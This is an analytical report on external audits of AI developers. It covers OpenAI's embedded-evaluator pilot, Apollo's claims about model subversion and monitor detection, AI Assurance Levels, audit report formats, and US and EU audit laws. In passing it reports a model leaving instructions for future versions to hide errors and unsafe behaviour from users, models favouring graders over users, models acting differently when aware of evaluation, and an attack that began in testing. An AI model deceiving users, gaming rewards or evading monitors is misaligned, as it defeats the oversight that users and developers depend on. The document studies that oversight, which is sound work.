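On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more than this, pledging to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, explains the need for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators have usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before release, when the company may already have been using the model internally for months. Testing the model alone also reveals little about the monitors and procedures around it, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

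On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo and three other organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that they also support its commitments under the White House accord of September. Thezvi reproduces much of the announcement, which gives each assessor a different task:

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
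| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff may discuss confidential matters |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
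| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests, results and safety documents | No publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to models and systems, which OpenAI doesn't define | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. METR may set its own priorities within the run OpenAI selected. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second, broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but they had not settled its scope by November. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

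Goodfire's researchers study a model's internal calculations to help OpenAI find and fix faults. This work is useful but isn't an audit, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report from the US public broadcaster NPR, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself has said its access doesn't compare with an employee's.

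Critics also object to OpenAI's influence over the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team, and that it sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the magazine's account of the restrictions matches the other accounts. Thezvi's more basic complaint is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

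These terms fall well short of what an employee has, but they are far better than what evaluators usually get before a release. WAMC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), also an NPR report, describes how OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power.

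### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assignment is the easiest to compare with an audit, because OpenAI has written down the claims that Apollo is supposed to test:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

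Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines subversion as a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of its successors. Apollo plans one public report on the first claim and another on the other three. Each is to set out Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess.

All four claims are negative or close to it. Even the fourth implies that the monitors would not miss any relevant reasoning. Apollo therefore needs to know what it hasn't seen almost as much as it needs good evidence.

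### What Apollo may say when evidence is missing

OpenAI can keep evidence from Apollo, or from Apollo's readers, at several points. The agreement gives Apollo something to say in each case:

| What OpenAI does | Limits on its reasons | What Apollo may say publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds material from Apollo | Only technical infeasibility, security risk or protection of intellectual property | What it could not see or assess |
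| Redacts Apollo's report | Only confidentiality, and never merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Declines to attest to what an employee said | None that Apollo has announced | That OpenAI declined, and how this limits its conclusions |

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because it could make the company look bad. That promise is valuable, but Apollo may find it hard to enforce, because if OpenAI withholds a file on security grounds, Apollo can't check that reason without seeing the file.

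If OpenAI withholds the monitoring records for October, Apollo has a scope limitation and may have to disclaim a conclusion about that month. Apollo's conclusion can stand if it reads the records and OpenAI then redacts them from the published report, though readers have to take more of it on trust. A blacked-out paragraph looks the same in either case, so a clear report would state which happened.

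The attestation rule covers what Apollo learns by talking to staff. Apollo can't publish such information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. Apollo can report this if OpenAI confirms it, or if the gap shows up in the monitor's own logs. If OpenAI won't confirm it and the logs are unavailable, Apollo has to leave out what the engineer said. It might then write:

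*OpenAI declined to attest to a statement by a member of its staff that bears on whether its monitors covered all internal use. We could not establish the facts in another way, and we express no conclusion on that question.*

The rule is sensible because the engineer may have misremembered or been talking about a test system, and a formal statement from the company is usually more reliable than a remark over lunch. But damaging facts that only a few employees know will be the hardest for Apollo to establish by itself. Apollo could help readers judge how often this mattered by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined.

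Apollo calls its permission to describe these limits "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. It improves on the summer's review, in which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their summary. Readers also learn more from these disclosures than from the bare notice of OpenAI's approval in METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The rules on whom Apollo may talk to could do more harm than the redactions. Apollo can suggest employees for OpenAI's approved list. If someone who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. According to Infobae, Apollo also has to keep a record of formal conversations. These rules would discourage an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly. Von Arx said that employees "tell you what you're missing", which matters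 most for negative claims, because the assessors may not know which record to ask for.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to restrict outsiders. Evaluators often work with several competing companies, and Reuters reported in October that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. If a training method is stolen, the developer could lose a lead that it spent billions of dollars to build. An evaluator who learns one of OpenAI's methods will still know it after the assessment ends, even without copying a file.

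In September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after its security team suspected them of giving an outside AI-safety researcher information about the internal designs of its models. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

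Thezvi points out that, whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to say as little as possible to outsiders. The post also quotes Balesni, who recalls that external auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access even after Altman had made his pledge.

Anthropic also protects its model designs. In October, it announced that METR staff would get employee-like access to its office space, hardware and internal tools. It told employees to share information with METR staff except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it said had a high risk of leaking.

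These concerns are a good reason to control how assessors read and copy evidence, but a weaker reason to limit which questions they can answer. The summer review showed that outsiders could read OpenAI's internal code on devices that stayed in the building. But it involved two people for three weeks and concerned monitoring. Apollo is sending six people for four months and has asked for a closer look at training, where OpenAI has more commercial secrets to lose. OpenAI could reasonably want tighter controls for that, as long as Apollo can still see enough to assess the claims.

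### "One part of one model's training"

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while the two sides were still talking.

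According to Infobae, which relays a TechCrunch report, Chen also said that the assessors have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and can contact staff. He said Apollo can ask for more. He confirmed that he meant the reinforcement-learning run that has used the most compute.

Meinke and Chen could be describing the same access, since OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run is one part of one model's training. They disagree about whether Apollo will get anything else, because Meinke described the full scope of the access and Chen described the initial access. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) quotes an OpenAI technical employee who says the part in question is the complete training history of a frontier model. That would be considerably more than Chen described, so it needs better confirmation.

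The November announcement at least partly supports Meinke's complaint. For the first stage alone, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with relevant training data, test results and records of changes to training. One run of one model is less than that. But OpenAI chooses what counts as "selected" and "relevant", and it may have planned to start with one run and add others.

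Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that OpenAI is offering less access than it announced in November, that the November terms already fell short of Altman's pledge, and that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Nightingale expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had previously said the pilot's terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

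Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI hasn't said which part of Meinke's statement is wrong. No source gives a date for Apollo's final report. According to Faisal, talks were still going on on 5 December. A dated list of what Apollo asked for, what it received and why OpenAI refused the rest would settle most of the argument. The list would reveal few secrets if Apollo described each item in general terms.

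A financial auditor who expected such limits to lead to a disclaimer would normally have agreed on narrower claims before starting. If limits were imposed later, the auditor would normally have raised them with management and then the board. Apollo complained on social media, which was a much rougher way to apply pressure but told the public about the problem before the final report.

### What one run could show about the four claims

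If Apollo got everything from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and nothing from anywhere else, it would have the rewards, the reasoning the model wrote during training, the monitors' output and the ability to query checkpoints. This access would support some conclusions quite well.

| Claim | What the run could show | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Whether this run rewarded it | Narrowed to this run |
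| Strong evaluations do not elicit subversion | How this run's checkpoints behave in Apollo's tests | Supported for those checkpoints and tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Almost nothing | Disclaimer |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Whether the monitors catch known examples from this run | Narrowed to those monitors and kinds of reasoning |

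**Training incentives.** OpenAI can fairly argue that its largest reinforcement-learning run is the best place to look, because rewards shape behaviour most directly during reinforcement learning. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training progresses. Apollo could look for the same pattern in this run, and for cases where subversion earned a high reward.

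Finding no such cases would not quite establish the claim, even for this run. If Apollo's staff read 3,000 randomly chosen training episodes and find none that rewarded subversion, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one episode in 1,000 did so. In a run of ten million episodes, almost 10,000 could still have rewarded subversion. The calculation also assumes that the staff recognise subversion whenever they see it. The result would not be evidence about the model's earlier training or OpenAI's other models.

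Apollo needs much less evidence to show that the claim is false. UA.News reports that OpenAI has already published one worrying example, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began during its training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If Apollo found something similar in the run it was examining, and the rewards had encouraged it, that could justify an adverse conclusion on the first claim, and Apollo would not need access to any other run.

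**Tests and red teaming.** This claim depends least on records from elsewhere, because Apollo can create its own evidence by testing the checkpoints. It should be able to say whether its tests elicited subversion from the models it examined. If OpenAI trains a model further before using it, someone has to repeat the tests on the new version. Apollo and OpenAI have also shown that a model's behaviour can change when it is aware of being evaluated, so even a long series of clean results can't show what the model would do when it thinks nobody is watching.

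Training records don't show what models did after staff started using them for real work. Apollo would need logs from internal deployments and some assurance that the logs were complete. Without both, it would have to disclaim a conclusion, however thoroughly it had studied the training.

This claim also depends on what counts as internal use. The Hugging Face attack began during a test, so OpenAI could say that it falls outside the claim. Apollo should agree with OpenAI in advance on which models, dates and activities the claim covers. Otherwise, OpenAI could satisfy it by classifying every incident as testing.

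**Detecting the reasoning.** Apollo could insert examples of subversive reasoning into the run's transcripts and count how many the monitors catch. Catching 190 out of 200 would be good evidence that these monitors catch similar examples, but weaker evidence that they catch unfamiliar strategies. The lie-detection probes that Goyal and colleagues tested, for instance, did much worse on new kinds of lies. If OpenAI uses different monitors in training and in internal use, Apollo would have to test both.

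Trade secrets could limit this last conclusion more than any other. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are useful only if the model does much of its important thinking in writing. The three researchers OpenAI fired say they had warned the company that new model designs could make AI systems harder to understand or control. If OpenAI withheld such a design as a trade secret, Apollo might be able to measure how well the monitors read the transcripts but not how much of the model's reasoning the transcripts contained.

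## AI Assurance Levels and report formats

Outside reviews of AI companies range from SecureBio's four days with an unreleased model to Apollo's four months inside OpenAI. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far to trust each review. A level grades the auditor's confidence in a conclusion, so a finding that a company's safeguards are very poor could have a high level.

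### The four levels

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Weeks to a few months | Months or longer | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information | Some access to the inside of key systems; samples of training and test logs; compute allocation records; staff interviews | All models, training data and relevant staff; authority to examine anything | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice |
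| Reliance on the developer's word | Heavy | Documents guide the work, but conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Auditor directly checks every material part of the safety argument | Several independent teams check the evidence and the monitoring tools |
| Deception | Cannot detect deliberate concealment | Can catch cherry-picked results; assumes no active deception | Detects most concealment, but not the most sophisticated | Aims to catch well-resourced, determined cheats |
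| Typical conclusion | No evidence of a problem in one system | Sampled tests and decisions happened as described | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compliance, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests on one system and accepts most of what the company says about everything else, including how it trained the model. The conclusion goes out of date quickly and is of little use for judging the company's other models. This work would not count as an audit in some other fields, but Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice in AI and count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term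 goal for the leading companies.

AAL-2 auditors compare the company's statements with its records. They repeat a sample of its safety tests, ask staff whether decisions really followed the release checklist, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose careless work, but the auditor still has to assume that the samples are representative. The paper predicted that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in its length and some of the records it covers. However, AAL-2 includes interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams, while OpenAI chooses which staff may discuss confidential matters with Apollo.

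AAL-3 covers all of a company's activities, and someone other than the company must pay the auditor. Its conclusions still assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side has to allow for cheating by the other. Auditors would take some hardware apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn a bounty for reporting unaccounted compute. A completely new method of evasion might still succeed.

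Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. They tentatively suggest early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if large investments begin soon. One obstacle is that small acts can have large consequences, such as carrying a model's parameters out of a data centre on a USB stick. Another is that the evidence an auditor needs often contains trade secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an outsider evaluate a model while both sides keep their secrets, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

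These limits matter especially for compute claims, which auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take on trust because accounting for compute is technically difficult. An AAL-2 auditor would see allocation records but would have to assume that the company had declared every cluster. Removing that assumption requires at least AAL-3.

### Stating the level and the gap separately

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes the whole audit, but missing evidence affects only the claims that depend on it. Suppose an AAL-2 audit covers 12 claims. The auditor confirms 11, but the log supporting the twelfth, about a safety test, has disappeared. "Audited at AAL-2" would be true of the audit as a whole, but readers would wrongly assume that the auditor had checked the safety test to that standard. The report needs to include a disclaimer about that claim beside the level.

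An auditor can also have every record that AAL-2 requires and still be unable to confirm that the company has no undisclosed training runs. In that case, the report should state that the limitation comes from the chosen assurance level, not from missing records.

The main text of the paper does not specify whether an auditor who begins at AAL-2 and loses access halfway through should lower the level, keep it with an exception, or stop the audit. It does recommend that access agreements specify when a company may restrict or revoke access, and that an independent mediator settle disputes quickly. It also recommends that the report list anything the auditor excluded and why, including denial of access. Certification should drop automatically when its underlying assumptions fail, but the paper's examples concern later changes to the system or company.

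Brundage and colleagues also say that auditors should draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents. These standards support the proposal less than the citation suggests, since both require evidence of an error before an auditor issues an adverse opinion. A refusal may still be a good reason to examine related claims more closely.

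Whether an audit keeps its level should depend on what the auditor lost. If one log is lost, the level still holds for the other claims. But if the company cancels all staff interviews and cuts off access to the inside of its models, the remaining work no longer fits AAL-2. The report should then state that the audit began at AAL-2 and ended at AAL-1, and give the date and reason for the change.

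Lowering the level would be a poor remedy for a single missing log, because AAL-1 lets the auditor rely heavily on the developer's written representations. The auditor would accept the developer's statement in place of the log, and the conclusion would no longer show the gap. A developer could then benefit from withholding an embarrassing log.

### What three report formats ask for

Two documents from 2025 partly overlap with the list of report contents in the paper on assurance levels. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws on 25 earlier papers and interviews with experts to propose a checklist for describing the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card records who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, any conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes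 how the forum's member AI companies use outside assessors.

None of the three is binding. The audit card is a "flexible guide", and the forum says it is describing its members' current practice, not setting standards or covering AI auditing in general. Blanks in the forum's column below therefore don't mean that it failed to keep a commitment.

| Field | Brundage and colleagues | Staufer and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
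|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks covered, exclusions and the reasons for them | System version, parts tested and left out, threats considered | Depends on the risk and purpose; no list for the report |
| Access | Assurance level, plus any denial of access | Depth of access, documents received, restrictions, time, staff and computing power | "Only the minimum information necessary"; no rule on reporting it |
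| Redactions | Full report for the board and relevant executives; a public summary that the auditor attests is fair | What the public version omits, and who receives which findings | No rule on disclosing them |
| Assumptions | Stated with the findings, including why the evidence represents the whole company | Premises behind the tests, and how results relate to real use | Assessors may look for unstated assumptions in the developer's reasoning |
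| Expiry | Conditions for validity, and changes that require a new review | Changes that would make the findings obsolete, and how long they should last | Warns that some reviews describe a single point in time; no expiry rule |

The biggest disagreement is about access. Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to satisfy outsiders, while the Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive no more than they need. These positions are compatible if the auditor decides what is needed, but they differ greatly if the developer does. The audit card doesn't settle who should decide, but readers can see the result because the card covers which parts of the system the developer put off limits and whether the auditors had enough time.

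All three could require more explanation of redactions. An attestation that a summary is fair is useful, but readers can't tell from it which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI at least lets Apollo explain how a redaction affects its findings.

Reports have often left these fields blank. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. Eighteen acknowledged limitations and 12 mentioned assumptions, but only seven gave any details about access or resources. None explained what would make its findings obsolete. DeepSeek's report on V3 averaged 0.56 out of 2, with no points for assumptions or access. These scores measure how much the reports disclosed about their evaluations, so a careful evaluation would score badly if its report gave few details. They are also too old to show whether reporting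 has improved since.

### When a finding should expire

Brundage and colleagues would check more often the things that change faster. Governance might need a thorough review once or twice a year, while a new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would cover the behaviour of public systems, which can change within days. Each certification would specify the model version, safety settings and type of deployment it covers, and list the changes that require another review. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has agreed on how large a change in capability should require one.

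An expiry condition for a claim about the past, such as a compute total, should name the kinds of new evidence that would reopen it. If an auditor confirms that a finished training run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a new safety filter doesn't affect that figure, but the auditor would need to re-examine it if someone found an undeclared cluster or a mistake in the chip inventory. A fixed end date makes more sense for a claim about how a model behaves now.

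### One missing log, reported two ways

In a hypothetical AAL-2 audit, a developer claims that on 3 March, two weeks before release, it tested whether version 4.2 of its model could help with biological weapons. It says the model answered 14 percent of 300 questions correctly, below the company's limit of 25 percent. The auditor finds the questions and a slide with the score, but no log of the test. Staff say they lost the log when they moved files to a new storage system in April. In June, the auditor puts the same questions to the released model, which answers 15 percent correctly.

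An inadequate report might say:

*We conducted this audit at AAL-2. Some evaluation records were unavailable, but nothing we saw suggests that the model exceeds the developer's safety limit.*

Both sentences are true, but a reader can't tell which test they concern or whether the auditor confirmed it took place. The phrase "nothing we saw" can also lead readers to treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a common flaw in safety reasoning.

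An adequate report would be longer:

*We conducted this audit at AAL-2, except for one claim. The developer says that it tested version 4.2 on 3 March and that the model scored 14 percent. It could not give us the log, which it says it lost in April. We saw the questions and a slide reporting the score, and we interviewed three members of staff. We express no conclusion on whether the test took place before release or on the score.*

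*In our own test on 10 June, the released version scored 15 percent, below the developer's limit of 25 percent. We assume that the developer did not train the model on these questions. This result no longer applies if the developer changes the model, its safety filters or the tools it can use, and it expires on 10 December. The public version of this report omits the questions, which could help an attacker. We removed nothing else that bears on these findings.*

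The second version separates what the developer did in March from what the model could do in June. The new test supports only the June claim. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a test may require a nearly identical model as well as the original prompts and scoring rules. The missing log would have recorded the settings. The similar scores are reassuring, but they don't prove that anyone ran the first test. The disclaimer on the March claim has no expiry date and stands until someone finds the log or equivalent evidence.

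Filling in every field takes time, which Staufer and colleagues acknowledge could burden small auditing groups. They also point out that a complete card can contain false information. In this example, the storage move is still only the developer's explanation, so the auditor should look for a record of it.

### False precision and shopping for a level

A numbered scale can make audits look more comparable than they are. Each AAL combines duration, access, independence and resistance to deception, which don't always increase together. An auditor with full access to one model for three weeks would have some of the access that AAL-3 requires but only the duration of AAL-1. No level has a published error rate either, so a reader can't convert "moderate assurance" into a probability that the conclusion is right.

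Brundage and colleagues don't discuss this objection by name, but they call the levels "preliminary sketches" and say that policy analysis on how to design an oversight body should specify them more rigorously. In *The Launch of AVERI*, a post introducing the auditing research nonprofit he cofounded, Brundage says the paper provides "only a vision" and that real auditing standards need much more detail. The paper also proposes measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That would show whether auditors apply the standards consistently, but it would be weaker evidence that the auditors are right, since two auditors with the same incomplete log could make the same mistake.

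The other worry is that a developer could buy an AAL-1 audit of its safest product and advertise that it had passed an independent audit. The paper discusses a related problem, opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor who will give it a favourable answer. Its remedies include standard contracts, an oversight body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

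Those measures would make it harder to find a lenient auditor, but a company could still choose an easy level or an easy subject. The paper's best answer to that is its suggestion that government buyers could specify the level, the risks to cover and the auditor's qualifications before purchasing AI for fields such as health or defence. The same buyers could require the developer to print the number of disclaimed claims wherever it advertises the level, because "AAL-2, with no conclusion on 3 of 14 claims" is much harder to misuse than "AAL-2".

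## Audit laws and the White House accord

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The first audits are due in 2028. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that promises outside auditors much sooner but leaves nearly all the details to the companies.

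### Whom Illinois audits, and against what

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company that hired its first auditor in December 2028 might publish nothing until 2029.

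The compute threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. It covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but the definition doesn't mention failed experiments or teacher models. Developers count their own compute, and a company that considers itself below the threshold doesn't have to have its count audited. Poor records could make this a problem. If a company knows that a model took 84 million H100-hours but has no utilisation figures, the total could be anywhere from 6 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which spans the threshold.

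The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

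The audit covers claims about safety tests, because the report on each new model has to summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results. It mostly doesn't cover claims about training compute or training data, since Section 10 doesn't require developers to publish either. The auditor also doesn't have to confirm that the developer reported all serious incidents, because the duty to report them is in Section 15.

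### Access, records and the report

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes or copies.

The Act doesn't specify who decides what is reasonably necessary, and it doesn't mention interviews, which may matter more than documents. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that having a million documents is no more useful to them than having none.

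The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience of working with specialists in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report has to contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
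- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the names of the audit staff, their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts;
- the method and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a short summary and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove only what it needs to in order to protect interests such as trade secrets, security or public safety, and it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The Act entitles the two authorities to see only the redacted report.

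The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. If it redacts other information from published documents, it must keep that information for five years. The Act sets no retention period for scheduler logs, checkpoints or evaluation logs. A developer could delete the log of a safety test a month after the test without breaking the Act, unless it had promised in its own framework to keep the log.

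### Missing evidence under the Illinois Act

No provision covers incomplete evidence or an auditor who can't reach a conclusion, but two others partly fill the gap.

Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, so an auditor could reasonably follow those rules in qualifying or disclaiming a conclusion. But the legislature didn't name a standard or a body to write one, and Krywko reports that no standard defines a rigorous AI audit.

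Section 10 also requires the developer to give the auditor access to necessary materials. A developer that refuses has therefore broken one of the rules the auditor is checking, and the auditor must describe any material refusal. Losing a log doesn't break any rule in the section, because the developer has to share only what it has, and the Act doesn't tell it what to create or keep.

Suppose a developer's framework requires a test for help with biological weapons before every release. The developer released four models in 2028 but has test logs for only three. The auditor might write:

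*Except for the possible effects of the matter described below, in our opinion the developer substantially complied with Section 10 in 2028. The developer could not give us a log of the biological-weapons test that its framework requires for one of its four releases, and we could not establish in another way whether it ran the test.*

If the log had survived and shown that staff skipped the test, the auditor would have reported a deviation. The attorney general could then have sued the developer for breaking its own framework. Without the log, the attorney general has only a doubt about whether staff ran the test. A developer can therefore be better off with no record than with a damaging one, unless its framework also requires staff to keep test logs. The Act requires developers to follow their frameworks but doesn't require those frameworks to include a rule about keeping logs.

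### California, New York, the EU and the federal bill

In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* noted that neither California nor New York required independent audits. Both states had similar laws on publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents.

California has since enacted two more laws in this area, SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. The draft of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Neither draft would have required developers to commission an audit. Legislators often rewrite bills heavily before passing them, so the drafts are a better guide to the laws' purpose than to their current requirements.

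| | Rule | State of play in December 2026 | Outside audit | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | EU AI Act | Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026 | No yearly audit; the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts | Documents, information and access to the model, on demand |
| Enacted | California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | Published framework and model reports; incident reports within 15 days |
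| Enacted | New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| Enacted | Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in January 2028 | Every year | Much the same as New York, plus the material the auditor reasonably needs |
| Proposed | Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Every year | Published framework and incident reports |
| Voluntary | White House accord | Companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Yes, but with no stated frequency | Not specified |

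Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the incident deadlines, which apply to a narrow set of events. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Illinois has a similar exception for models that deceive their developer during a test designed to provoke deception. An auditor who treated the incident reports as a complete list of what went wrong would miss incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

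Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, following the Code means using independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. It also means keeping documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, twice the period that Illinois sets for redacted information. The documentation describes the model and its risk assessments, but doesn't necessarily include the raw logs that an auditor would need to confirm a compute total.

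Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes an annual independent audit of whether large developers comply with the bill. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, these audits would start within a year, or 90 days after a developer qualifies.

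The bill would also license private organisations to verify developers' work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, praises the bill for letting verifiers compete on method while allowing the government to revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable. Illinois has no equivalent sanction for verifiers, since all of its penalties apply to developers.

Trahan's office said the bill would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress passed it soon enough, federal audits could replace the Illinois ones before any Illinois audit had taken place. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped in mid-September for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

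### What compulsion changes

When a developer refuses to hand over a record, an auditor working under a contract can withdraw or, if the contract allows it, report the refusal. METR had only these options at OpenAI. Apollo's agreement is unusual mainly because it specifies what Apollo may say about a refusal.

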